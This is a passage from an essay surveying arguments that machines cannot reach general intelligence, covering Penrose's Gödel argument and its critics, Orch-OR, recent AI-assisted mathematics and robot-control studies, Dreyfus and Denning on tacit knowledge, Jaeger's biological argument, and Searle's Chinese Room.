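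Some critics write a version of the Gödel sentence about Penrose himself. The roboticist Hans Moravec's version is "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Other people can see that it is true, but Penrose cannot accept it without making a mistake, and nobody concludes that he is less intelligent than his readers. Penrose calls such sentences a travesty of his argument, which concerns the methods of proof available to mathematicians as a community, not one person's beliefs.

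### Penrose's new argument

Near the end of its third chapter, *Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Penrose calls the central new argument of the book. It doesn't require anyone to examine a system and see that it is sound. Suppose a mathematician comes across a formal system F and wonders whether F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use. Penrose writes this supposition as "I am F". The mathematician reasons:

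1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof lead only to truths, so F is sound.
2. F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", is then sound as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out, from the supposition that I am F, that G(F′) is true, and F′ should be able to do the same.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

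Chalmers regards this as much stronger than the earlier arguments, but finds a flaw in its assumption that mathematicians can be certain of their own soundness. Adapting a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this certainty leads to contradiction on its own. The proof uses a sentence G that is true exactly when a certain reasoner does not believe G. If the reasoner believed G, it would know that it believed G, but would also infer from G that it did not. So if the reasoner is consistent, it does not believe G, and G is true. The reasoner can follow this argument, so if it is certain that it is consistent, it will conclude that G is true, and its beliefs will then contradict each other. The argument does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, so Chalmers concludes that Penrose has blamed the contradiction on the wrong premise, and that even if we are sound, we cannot know it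 with complete certainty.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can trust their methods if they limit that trust to claims that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers's sentence G is not such a claim, so a reasoner that makes only claims of this kind can believe in its own soundness without contradiction. Logicians often avoid paradoxes with similar restrictions, such as reasoning about sets of numbers and sets of those sets but not about the set of all sets.

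For more than twenty years, no one tested Penrose's new argument in a full formal theory of truth and provability. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to sentences about truth and provability, and such sentences can produce paradoxes like the liar. He built a theory, DTK, that handles them without paradox. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine.

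*Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps of Penrose's argument that Koellner rejects, by reading the formulas as statements of arithmetic, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. It does find a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only by relying on what it calls a pathological feature. So nobody has a sound proof from Gödel's theorems that the mind is not a computer, and Koellner's results don't help to prove that it is one.

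### Can a system prove its own consistency?

Logicians usually take the second incompleteness theorem to show that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts the theorem but disputes this reading. Con(PA), the sentence that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove, is a single statement about all numbers. Artemov argues that it is stronger than consistency because the axioms cannot exclude unintended "infinite" numbers. Consistency concerns only real, finite derivations.

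Artemov proves the consistency of Peano Arithmetic one derivation at a time. Each derivation is finite, so its formulas have a maximum complexity. Peano Arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity, and can prove that the derivation's axioms are true, that each step preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is false. The derivation therefore does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov gives a program that writes out such a proof for every derivation, and a single finite proof, in Peano Arithmetic, that the program always succeeds. No single truth definition works for all levels of complexity, so the separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

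Artemov concludes that a machine can establish its own consistency, and that this undercuts Lucas and Penrose. The result does weaken versions of their argument in which people can establish that their own reasoning is consistent and machines cannot. But Lucas can still appeal to the Gödel sentence itself, which remains unprovable by the machine. The point about the conditional answers that appeal without relying on Artemov's result.

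The *Journal of Logic and Computation* published Artemov's consistency proof in 2025, and other logicians have extended his method, in one case to standard set theory. His interpretation is more contentious. He presents it as a correction of philosophical orthodoxy, and quotes the *Encyclopædia Britannica* for the view he opposes. He concedes that his method needs an informal judgement about which programs count, because a trick program can meet the formal requirement without giving any reason to believe that the system is consistent. He argues that the traditional approach needs a similar judgement about which sentence really expresses consistency.

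### Quantum physics in the brain

Penrose rejects dualism, so he needs a physical explanation for an ability that no computer has. Known physics does not offer one. Computers can simulate classical physics and standard quantum theory, though slowly. Quantum theory leaves single outcomes to chance, but a computer can draw them at random with the same odds. If the brain obeys these theories, a big enough computer could simulate it. Penrose therefore has to deny that all physics is computable (the physical Church–Turing thesis), and he looks for the exception where quantum theory is least settled.

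A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but a measurement always finds it in one of them. Standard quantum theory gives the probability of each result but doesn't explain when or how the superposition ends. Penrose proposes that gravity ends it, a process he calls objective reduction. In Einstein's theory, mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once would give space-time two shapes at once. Penrose argues that this combination is unstable and lasts roughly *T* = *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. The larger *E* is, the sooner the superposition ends, so a cat would settle into one state almost instantly, while an electron could stay in a superposition almost for ever.

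Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside brain cells. They are built from a protein called tubulin, which can take different shapes. In orchestrated objective reduction, the theory he and Penrose developed, many tubulins enter a shared superposition of shapes, and when enough mass is involved, gravity makes the superposition collapse into a single state. Penrose suggests that one such collapse might alter connections among thousands of neurons at once. The non-computable element would be *which* state results, not when the collapse happens.

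He admits that the theory which would govern these choices "has yet to be discovered", and says his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are far from conclusive. In the existing models closest to his own, the choices are random. Randomness does not help his argument, because a mathematician whose brain made random choices would have no better access to truth than a computer with a random number generator.

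The missing theory would also have to be very unusual. Gödel's reasoning applies to Turing machines, to imaginary machines with an "oracle" that determines whether any given program will stop, and to still more powerful machines built on those. Penrose accepts that his argument, if right, rules out all of these as models of the mind. So even a brain process that solved the halting problem, which no computer can do, would not be enough to explain human understanding as he describes it.

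Quantum effects in the brain would not establish non-computability either, since a brain could depend on them and still do only what a computer could. Campero and colleagues classify the two objections separately, placing "beyond Turing computability" among those about inputs and outputs and "quantum properties" among those about physical make-up.

Such effects may also not last long enough in a brain. A superposition quickly becomes entangled with surrounding molecules and stops behaving like a superposition, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule, whereas processes connected with thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different kind of superposition, with much larger separations than their theory requires.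 Their corrected estimate was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, up to a billion times longer than Tegmark's but still hundreds of times shorter than the fortieth of a second that a conscious event usually lasts in their theory. They suggested that ordered water and charged layers around the microtubules could make superpositions last long enough.

Experiments since then give some support to the idea that microtubules matter, but not to the rest of the theory. In 2024 a team at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This fits the idea that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but they could do so through ordinary chemistry. The same year, another group reported a quantum effect at room temperature, in which light-absorbing molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively.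 Neither experiment detected a superposition that lasted as long as the theory requires, a collapse caused by gravity, or a result that no computer could produce.

Even if Penrose is right about all of this, it does not follow that machine intelligence will never exist. His argument is about computers. If microtubules use a non-computable process, engineers who understood it might build a device that uses it too, perhaps with tubulin grown in a laboratory. To rule that out, Penrose would have to show that the process can occur only in living brains, and his argument from Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think so.

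### Machines that do mathematics

In 2017 Penrose drew attention to a chess position in which White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks and three bishops. Chess programs rated it overwhelmingly won for Black, but a human player can see that it is a draw. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can leave the pawns alone and keep moving the king on light squares forever. Penrose took the programs' failure as a sign that they lack understanding.

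The programs failed to recognise that the position was blocked. They searched through possible moves and scored the results by rules that gave great weight to extra pieces, and a human composer had arranged the position to make that scoring misleading. But recognising a blocked position is a computable task. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a program could in principle work out the correct result of every one. The example shows a weakness in one kind of program, which programmers could correct.

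Research mathematics is a harder test, and much closer to what Penrose had in mind. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its present form from 1939. It concerns functions that move points around in space according to polynomial formulas. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never crushes space near any point, and the conjecture held that another polynomial function could then always undo it. The counterexample sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

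(*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(1 + 3*u*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(1 + 3*u*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*), where *u* = 1 + *xy*.

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Readers can check the three points by hand.

People had a part in this. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem, Alpöge put it to the model, and several independent mathematicians verified the answer. Some mathematicians had reservations about its value. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said that a counterexample teaches much less than a proof would have, and Mathew said he would like to be able to explain why the counterexample works.

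In August 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, made a more general criticism, reported in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He wrote that language models could prove difficult statements, but that their strongest proofs did not match their strongest disproofs. He thought they lacked a "nose", a sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to give it up. He attributed this to published proofs, which leave out the dead ends and so give models little chance to learn from them. His criticism is about how people train models, and training could fix the problem. Gowers expected the models to overcome it and made no claim about what they would never do.

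Three months later, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

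These results do not refute the Gödel argument. Every theorem that Lean certifies follows from the axioms of a formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines can derive such theorems. Given unlimited time, a simple program could find every theorem of a system by listing all possible derivations, shortest first. The Gödel argument concerns truths that the machine's own formal system cannot prove, and a theorem that Lean has checked is not one of those, however hard it was to find.

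But the results do weaken Penrose's claim that mathematical discovery needs a non-computable faculty. Listing every possible derivation in turn would take longer than the age of the universe to reach a long proof. Penrose thinks mathematicians can find long proofs because they understand the ideas behind the symbols, and that this understanding is not computational. A computer, which can only compute, has now done much of the work of finding a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. So success at finding deep proofs is no longer evidence that the people who find them have a non-computable faculty.

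Penrose might reply that Claude borrowed its understanding from Alpöge and from the mathematicians whose work it learned from. He made a similar argument when the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a program could in principle store all the right responses in advance. Penrose said that whoever compiled the list would need understanding to get it right. Alpöge's guidance gives the reply about Claude some force. But nobody could have stored the proof in advance, because nobody had it, and human mathematicians also learn from teachers and books.

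The proof also answered the question Koellner had used as an example. Since the Riemann hypothesis is true, adding it to Peano Arithmetic gives a consistent system. Lucas's argument depends on people being able to see for themselves that such a system is consistent, but in this case nobody could until Alpöge and Claude produced the proof.

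## The view that intelligence needs a living body

Penrose looked inside brain cells for what machines lack, while other critics look to the whole body. Some argue that skill and common sense consist of bodily know-how, which nobody can write down for a computer. Others argue from biology that only a living thing can have goals of its own, and that general intelligence requires such goals.

### Know-how and common sense

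The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". He used the term "tacit knowledge" for what we know but cannot tell, such as how to ride a bicycle.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus named three human abilities that an analysis of thought in computer terms leaves out. People are dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, can tell the essential from the accidental, and can tolerate ambiguity. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that only beings with bodies can think in this informal way.

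Programs of the time recognised an object by checking a list of features, but Dreyfus observed that people often grasp the whole first and use it to interpret the details. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh fruit. A person who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither until they form the right expectation.

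Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus located these expectations in the body. He credited it with three abilities that no program had. First, the body anticipates what comes next without a definite list of possibilities. Second, it anticipates a whole, which gives the details their meaning. Third, it transfers a skill from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or even a glance.

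*Orderly Behavior Without Recourse to Rules*, a chapter of the same book, borrows an example about betting on horses from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A bettor reads in the obituary column that a jockey's mother died yesterday, and for once bets against what past results suggest. A computer might have a stored fact that people do worse than usual after a bereavement, but nobody could have labelled that fact in advance with every situation where it might matter, because there is no end to them. The computer would never finish checking every fact connected with the jockey, and if it skipped some, it may miss the one that matters. Dreyfus thought the bettor does no such search, because threats to winning stand out to someone who wants to pick a winner.

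In 1988 Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart took the idea further in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, where they suggested that common sense may not consist of facts at all. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years learns what they typically do and how to respond. The child may have no theory of liquids, and there may be none for a programmer to find.

### Denning's representation problem

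The computer scientist Peter Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, has restated the argument for the age of language models. He thinks AI research went wrong by following Turing's assumption that intelligence can exist without a body. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he believes machine learning cannot capture:

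- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and with our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills
- social and historical culture

Denning's main evidence on common sense is the Cyc project, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Its staff set out to write down the facts that everybody knows, and after forty years they had about 25 million entries. Programs that used the collection still did not become experts. Denning concludes that much of what makes people experts "cannot be articulated as propositions".

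He calls the underlying obstacle the representation problem. A computer can only process data and instructions in a physical form it can recognise. Tacit knowledge is hard to encode this way because nobody can say what it consists of or what to measure in the body to reveal it. A virtuoso violinist, for example, cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. If human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, computers cannot achieve it.

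One reply is that modern systems learn from examples and do not need anyone to spell things out. Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse answered it in a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. They pointed out that a language model infers everything from text. People are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and cannot write about it, so a model seems unlikely to recover it from what they have written.

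### Learning what nobody can state

"Encode" has two meanings in this argument. It can mean writing knowledge down as sentences or rules, as Cyc's staff tried to do, or storing whatever produces the skill in some physical form. A failure to write the knowledge down does not show that nobody can store what produces the skill.

People recognise faces, for example, without being able to say how, so programmers had no rules to write. In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati noted that machines acquired this and other tacit abilities once labelled examples became plentiful. A neural network starts with arbitrary connection strengths and guesses whose face a picture shows. A training procedure then adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many pictures. The finished network can name faces without containing a written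 description of any of them. Kambhampati's complaint is almost the opposite of Denning's, because he thinks researchers have become so attached to tacit learning that they neglect the explicit knowledge people could simply give to machines.

Speech recognition is a similar case. Dreyfus called speech the most striking demonstration of how perception depends on the whole, and wrote that "further progress is unlikely" on machines that take dictation. Engineers were then trying to cut speech into separate sounds and identify each by its features, and this method broke down beyond about a hundred sound patterns. Dreyfus was right about the method, but telephones now take dictation from almost anyone, using networks that were trained on recorded speech and have no body.

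Dreyfus recognized much of this himself. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that their main objection does not apply to neural networks, because a network can learn a subject without a theory of it. In a later essay on Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus wrote that simulated networks "exhibit crucial structural features" of the way a skilled person responds to a situation.

The brothers' one remaining doubt was whether networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples can be continued in many ways, and the examples alone do not determine which new cases are of the same type. People mostly agree about this, perhaps because they have similar bodies and needs. The brothers therefore thought a network might have to share our desires and emotions and have "a humanlike body" before it generalised as we do. This was a reasonable conjecture when networks were small. But what people write and record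 reflects their judgements of similarity, and a network can learn from it.

In *Speaking the language of the computer* (1998), Dreyfus discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", which the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used to explain why machine translation failed. A reader knows that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, though in a spy film the sentence might refer to a writing pen. Dreyfus said that conversation with computers was "not in principle impossible" but that the techniques of the day would probably never achieve it. People now converse daily with computers that use different techniques.

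Denning also weakens his own argument by expecting neural networks to develop a tacit knowledge of their own, which people will be unable to understand. If so, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody can put into words, despite the representation problem. His remaining claim is that human and machine tacit knowledge are alien to each other, which may be true of feelings. He says that a robot imitating a violinist could not grasp how the musician feels, but this is a point about consciousness and does not show that the robot would play badly.

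His point about text is stronger, but it applies only to systems that learn from text alone. A machine can also learn from video, recordings of movement and its own attempts.

### What robots can do

The best recent evidence comes from Apple, where Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026) connected general-purpose AI models to robot arms. The model received camera images, could write and run code, and commanded the arm's movements directly. It had no demonstrations to copy and no prewritten routines for grasping or placing. With Claude Opus 5.5 in control, a real arm succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve tasks, such as nesting cups and pushing four cubes into a straight row with a spatula. Two leading systems that had learned from robot demonstrations succeeded in 49 and 30.

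Some of the solutions were inventive. When the gripper could not grasp a book lying flat on a table, the model pushed the book until part of it stuck out over the edge. When a large fruit was too wide to grasp, the model pinned it against a heavier object, slid the gripper underneath and lifted it like a forklift.

Practice helped too. On 42 simulated tasks for two arms, success on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1% when the model could practise each task and keep notes on what had worked. The notes contained observations, strategies and code. The network itself did not change, so this improvement, at least, came from know-how that the model could write down.

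The arm's successful attempts took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds in which the arm waited while the model reasoned. In 1972 Dreyfus pointed out that a machine playing table tennis must finish its calculations before the ball arrives, which a controller that reasons for minutes could not do.

Other tests show larger gaps. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 40% of real-world trials without prior examples. Its success rate was 11.1% on simulated tasks that required exact alignment and combined turning with moving. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), the same model went from 2 successes in 36 trials to 23 after learning from its own attempts, but it failed every time at folding a towel and at sweeping up rubbish. Multi-fingered hands are harder still to control. In *HandsOn* (2026),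 a general model using simulated hands succeeded in between 1.1% and 7.6% of trials, depending on the type of task. It never succeeded with soft objects or with tasks that combined several skills.

A four-year-old can do some of these things, so anyone who includes physical work in the definition of AGI can reasonably say that machines have not reached it. But the failures do not look like a fixed barrier. Bagherieh and colleagues ran the same control software with different models on a set of 120 simulated tasks. The older Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of trials, and Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8%. Neither model had a living body, and the real arm had a two-fingered gripper and three cameras.

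Some roboticists accept part of Denning's criticism but not his conclusion. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, calls language models sophisticated "calculators" for words and denies that language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. For roboticists, this is a reason to connect models to the physical world.

### Knowledge that belongs to a society

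Some defenders of tacit knowledge no longer base their case on bodily skill, only on social knowledge. According to Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, the sociologist Harry Collins grants that further inquiry could make an apprentice's skills explicit, and that even the body's know-how could in principle be made explicit too. Collins makes an exception only for the knowledge people have as members of a society. Lowney, who defends the wider view, thinks this concedes too much.

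Denning and Rousse put the social argument in terms of promises. A promise creates expectations, and a person who breaks it loses trust. They say in Communications of the ACM that language models cannot make commitments, and that when a model causes damage we hold its designers responsible. But responsibility is partly a status that other people grant. A twelve-year-old cannot legally sign a mortgage, however well she understands it. Social knowledge is easier to test. Denning and Rousse mention that a waiter in an expensive restaurant speaks differently from a cashier in a late-night fast-food shop. A machine that gets the tone right has the relevant capability, whether or not it belongs to the society it learned from.

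### How organisms differ from algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes a biological argument that does not depend on what people can put into words. He counts seven abilities as essential to general intelligence: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He believes algorithms can handle only the first three, and learning only in part. He attributes this to three differences between organisms and algorithms.

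**Organisms make themselves.** Biologists call this autopoiesis. A living cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only under the right chemical conditions, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. The membrane is made of proteins and fats that the metabolism produced, and the cell dies if this cycle stops. Jaeger infers that a cell has a goal nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. A bacterium pursues that goal when it swims towards food. An algorithm has no such stake in its own existence, since people can store, erase and reload it without harm, and its aims always come from somebody else. Jaeger concludes that without goals of its own, an algorithm cannot be an agent or have general intelligence.

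**Organisms do not separate software from hardware.** Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, DNA contains the code for the enzymes that read DNA, so the "software" builds the "hardware" that runs it. The enzymes also have to fold before they work, a physical process that the code does not specify. Engineers, not the program, supply a robot's cameras and motors, along with the rules for turning light into data and data into movement. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm remains confined to a world of symbols, even when it controls a robot.

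**Organisms live in a large world.** The term comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who contrasted large worlds with small ones. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible steps. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an organism must work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general. It would have to search through the possibilities to find what is relevant, but to limit the search it would already have to know what is relevant, and so on without end. Dreyfus's bettor faced the same difficulty. In Jaeger's view, organisms avoid it because they need certain things to survive, so some features of their surroundings matter to them.

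Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply similar reasoning to affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer. A brick can be a doorstop, a weapon or a bookend, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Roli and his co-authors infer that algorithms cannot deal with uses that can't be listed in advance, and that only organisms can exploit new ones. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call agency and cognition "fundamentally not computational" in the subtitle of *Naturalizing relevance realization*.

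### Must goals come from staying alive?

The argument depends largely on what "setting one's own goals" means. If a goal counts as one's own only when it arises from self-maintenance, then no ordinary computer has goals of its own, but this follows from the definition and does not tell us which tasks a computer will fail at. If the phrase means deciding what to aim at without further instructions, it describes a capability that people can test for.

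The robot arm that pushed the book to the edge of the table was pursuing an aim nobody had mentioned. Jaeger could answer that a person still set the final goal, putting the book on a shelf, but most human work also serves a goal set by someone else. When a homeowner asks a surveyor to find out why a wall is damp, the surveyor's skill lies in turning that vague request into questions she can answer, and that skill would be the same if she had decided to investigate the wall herself.

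Jaeger says that agency in his sense requires no thought, and that bacteria have it. So self-maintenance is not enough for intelligence, and he must show that it is necessary. Every intelligent creature we know of is alive, but they all descend from common ancestors and share many other features, including DNA and a dependence on water, so we cannot tell from them which of these features intelligence needs. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to life in a similar way, but even if feeling depends on life, we would still not know what an unfeeling machine could do.

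A more promising version of the argument is that a creature's needs direct its attention, while a machine with nothing to lose has no reason to notice what matters. If this is right, machines will fail at open-ended tasks where nobody has marked the important features. But training might also direct attention. A procedure that rewards success over many tasks can shape what a network responds to, much as natural selection shaped what animals respond to by giving them drives they did not choose, such as hunger.

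Jaeger also concedes that he sees no reason why algorithms could not imitate self-making processes, and notes that mathematicians have long known how to produce self-reproducing patterns in simple simulated worlds. He argues that such a simulation would still be incomplete, relying partly on a mathematical argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. But he also cites computable models that capture the circular organisation of living things. If a simulation reproduced this organisation and its effects on behaviour, it would have the capabilities too, even if Jaeger were right that it was not alive.

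The 2022 paper *How Organisms Come to Know the World* claims that no machine's actions come from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter in an online discussion of the paper took this to mean memory, and objected that a language model has memory in its trained connections. This reading is incomplete because an organism's past activity also built the body that acts, but a task may require only the memory.

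### Working in a world that nobody has formalised

Jaeger says nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it. This is true of the data an algorithm receives, but its task may concern things outside the data. In the Apple tests, the model inferred from a blocked movement that there was a shelf it could not see. It also detected that the arm did not move quite as commanded, inferred that the camera settings were wrong, and allowed for the error afterwards. It had to infer both facts from incomplete and misleading information, which is how Jaeger describes life in a large world.

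Relying on sensors that someone else made does not confine a system to a small world either. A person with a cochlear implant hears through a microphone and processor that engineers designed, using a code they chose, but she can still follow an ambiguous conversation in a noisy room. Her brain, like everyone's, receives only signals and has to work out what caused them.

The regress argument about relevance would apply to living things as well as machines. If no mechanism could pick out what matters without first searching through everything, bacteria could not tell food from poison. Jaeger says they do so by "evolved mechanisms". These avoid the regress because they work well enough most of the time without considering every possibility. Learning can produce mechanisms of this kind in a machine. Training a language model adjusts how strongly each part of a text affects its interpretation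 of the rest. When the model reads a racing page and an obituary, the death of a jockey's mother can therefore influence its prediction without the model looking up facts under "horse racing" or anyone having labelled the connection. The model may still miss the connection, as human bettors often do.

The argument about affordances has a similar gap. Nobody can list every use of a brick, but a system does not need the full list to find one new use. The model that used a gripper as a forklift had no instructions to do so. Perhaps its training data contained forklifts, but human inventors also draw on things they have seen.

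### What the biological argument rules out

Even if Jaeger is right on every point, he does not rule out AGI. He calls it "extremely unlikely" in the present algorithmic framework and predicts that "if AGI is ever created, it will come out of a biological laboratory". He says it might take a system that builds its own hardware for its own purposes, a computer design without the usual separation of hardware and software, and materials far more adaptable than today's. He doubts that anyone will manage this soon, but leaves open whether anyone ever will. Roli and colleagues likewise say that AGI is not achievable "in the current algorithmic frame".

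Dreyfus made the same distinction. In 1965 he wrote that further progress on the hardest kinds of thinking would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing model for them. In 1972 he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being. Fjelland (2020) revives Dreyfus's argument that computers are not in the world and concludes from it that AGI is impossible in principle. That goes further than Dreyfus did, and to support it Fjelland would need to explain why a robot that moves things around and learns from the results is still not in the world.

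The biological argument therefore supports the claim that algorithms cannot produce intelligence, which is narrower than the claim that machine intelligence will never exist. Jaeger uses "machine" only for devices that work like Turing machines, so he would not apply the word to a thinking creature made in a laboratory. But if people had designed and built the creature, it would be a machine in the sense relevant to the broader claim, whatever its cells were made of.

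## The view that machines can act intelligently but never understand or feel

Penrose, Dreyfus and Denning all named things that computers would fail to do. Other critics hold that a machine could do whatever a person does and still understand nothing or feel nothing. Someone who takes this view can accept that AGI will exist, since AGI is defined by capability.

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that we could not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. He added that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination, like those teachers use to check whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it like a parrot. The examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's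 day". The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

Turing thought that Jefferson would not dismiss a machine that could keep up such a conversation. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but thought we could find out how well machines perform without solving the mystery first. Language models now hold conversations like this one, so the remaining dispute is about whether a machine has "felt" anything, as Jefferson required.

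### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that giving good answers does not amount to understanding. He began with a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Schank's program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called this claim "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

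His thought experiment goes like this:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, and more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program.
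5. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's.
6. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols by their form (syntax), and form alone does not give them meaning (semantics). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his wider target as functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states.

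The argument depends on the fifth step, which assumes that the machine performs perfectly. If the room gave poor answers, a supporter of strong AI could blame the program and ask for a better one. So the Chinese Room cannot show that there is any question a computer will fail to answer.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the room, doing the work of a processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still would not understand Chinese.

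This answer assumes that a person must be aware of any understanding that goes on inside them, but computers give us reason to doubt that. One computer can simulate another, and the simulated machine may hold a file that is missing from the first machine's own list of files. In the same way, the memorised rules might support an understanding of Chinese that the man has no access to. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second understanding is the system's good answers, and whether good answers are sufficient evidence is the point in dispute. His objection is fair, but it shows only that good answers do not prove understanding, which leaves open whether the system understands Chinese.

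The thought experiment also requires people to judge something far outside their experience. A language model with a hundred billion connection strengths does roughly two hundred billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word. A man doing one per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. The intuition that nothing understands Chinese in a room where a man shuffles cards may be no guide to a process so much larger.

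In the robot reply, the computer has a body, with a camera to see and arms to hammer nails. Its program would then connect its symbols to the world, as the critics in the last section demanded. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules. Dreyfus thought a suitable body might help a machine act intelligently. Searle argues that even if the robot could walk about and use tools competently, its program would still understand nothing.

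Other critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replied by imagining water pipes in place of the neurons. A man could reproduce the pattern of signals by looking up which valves to open, and Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies this pattern but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

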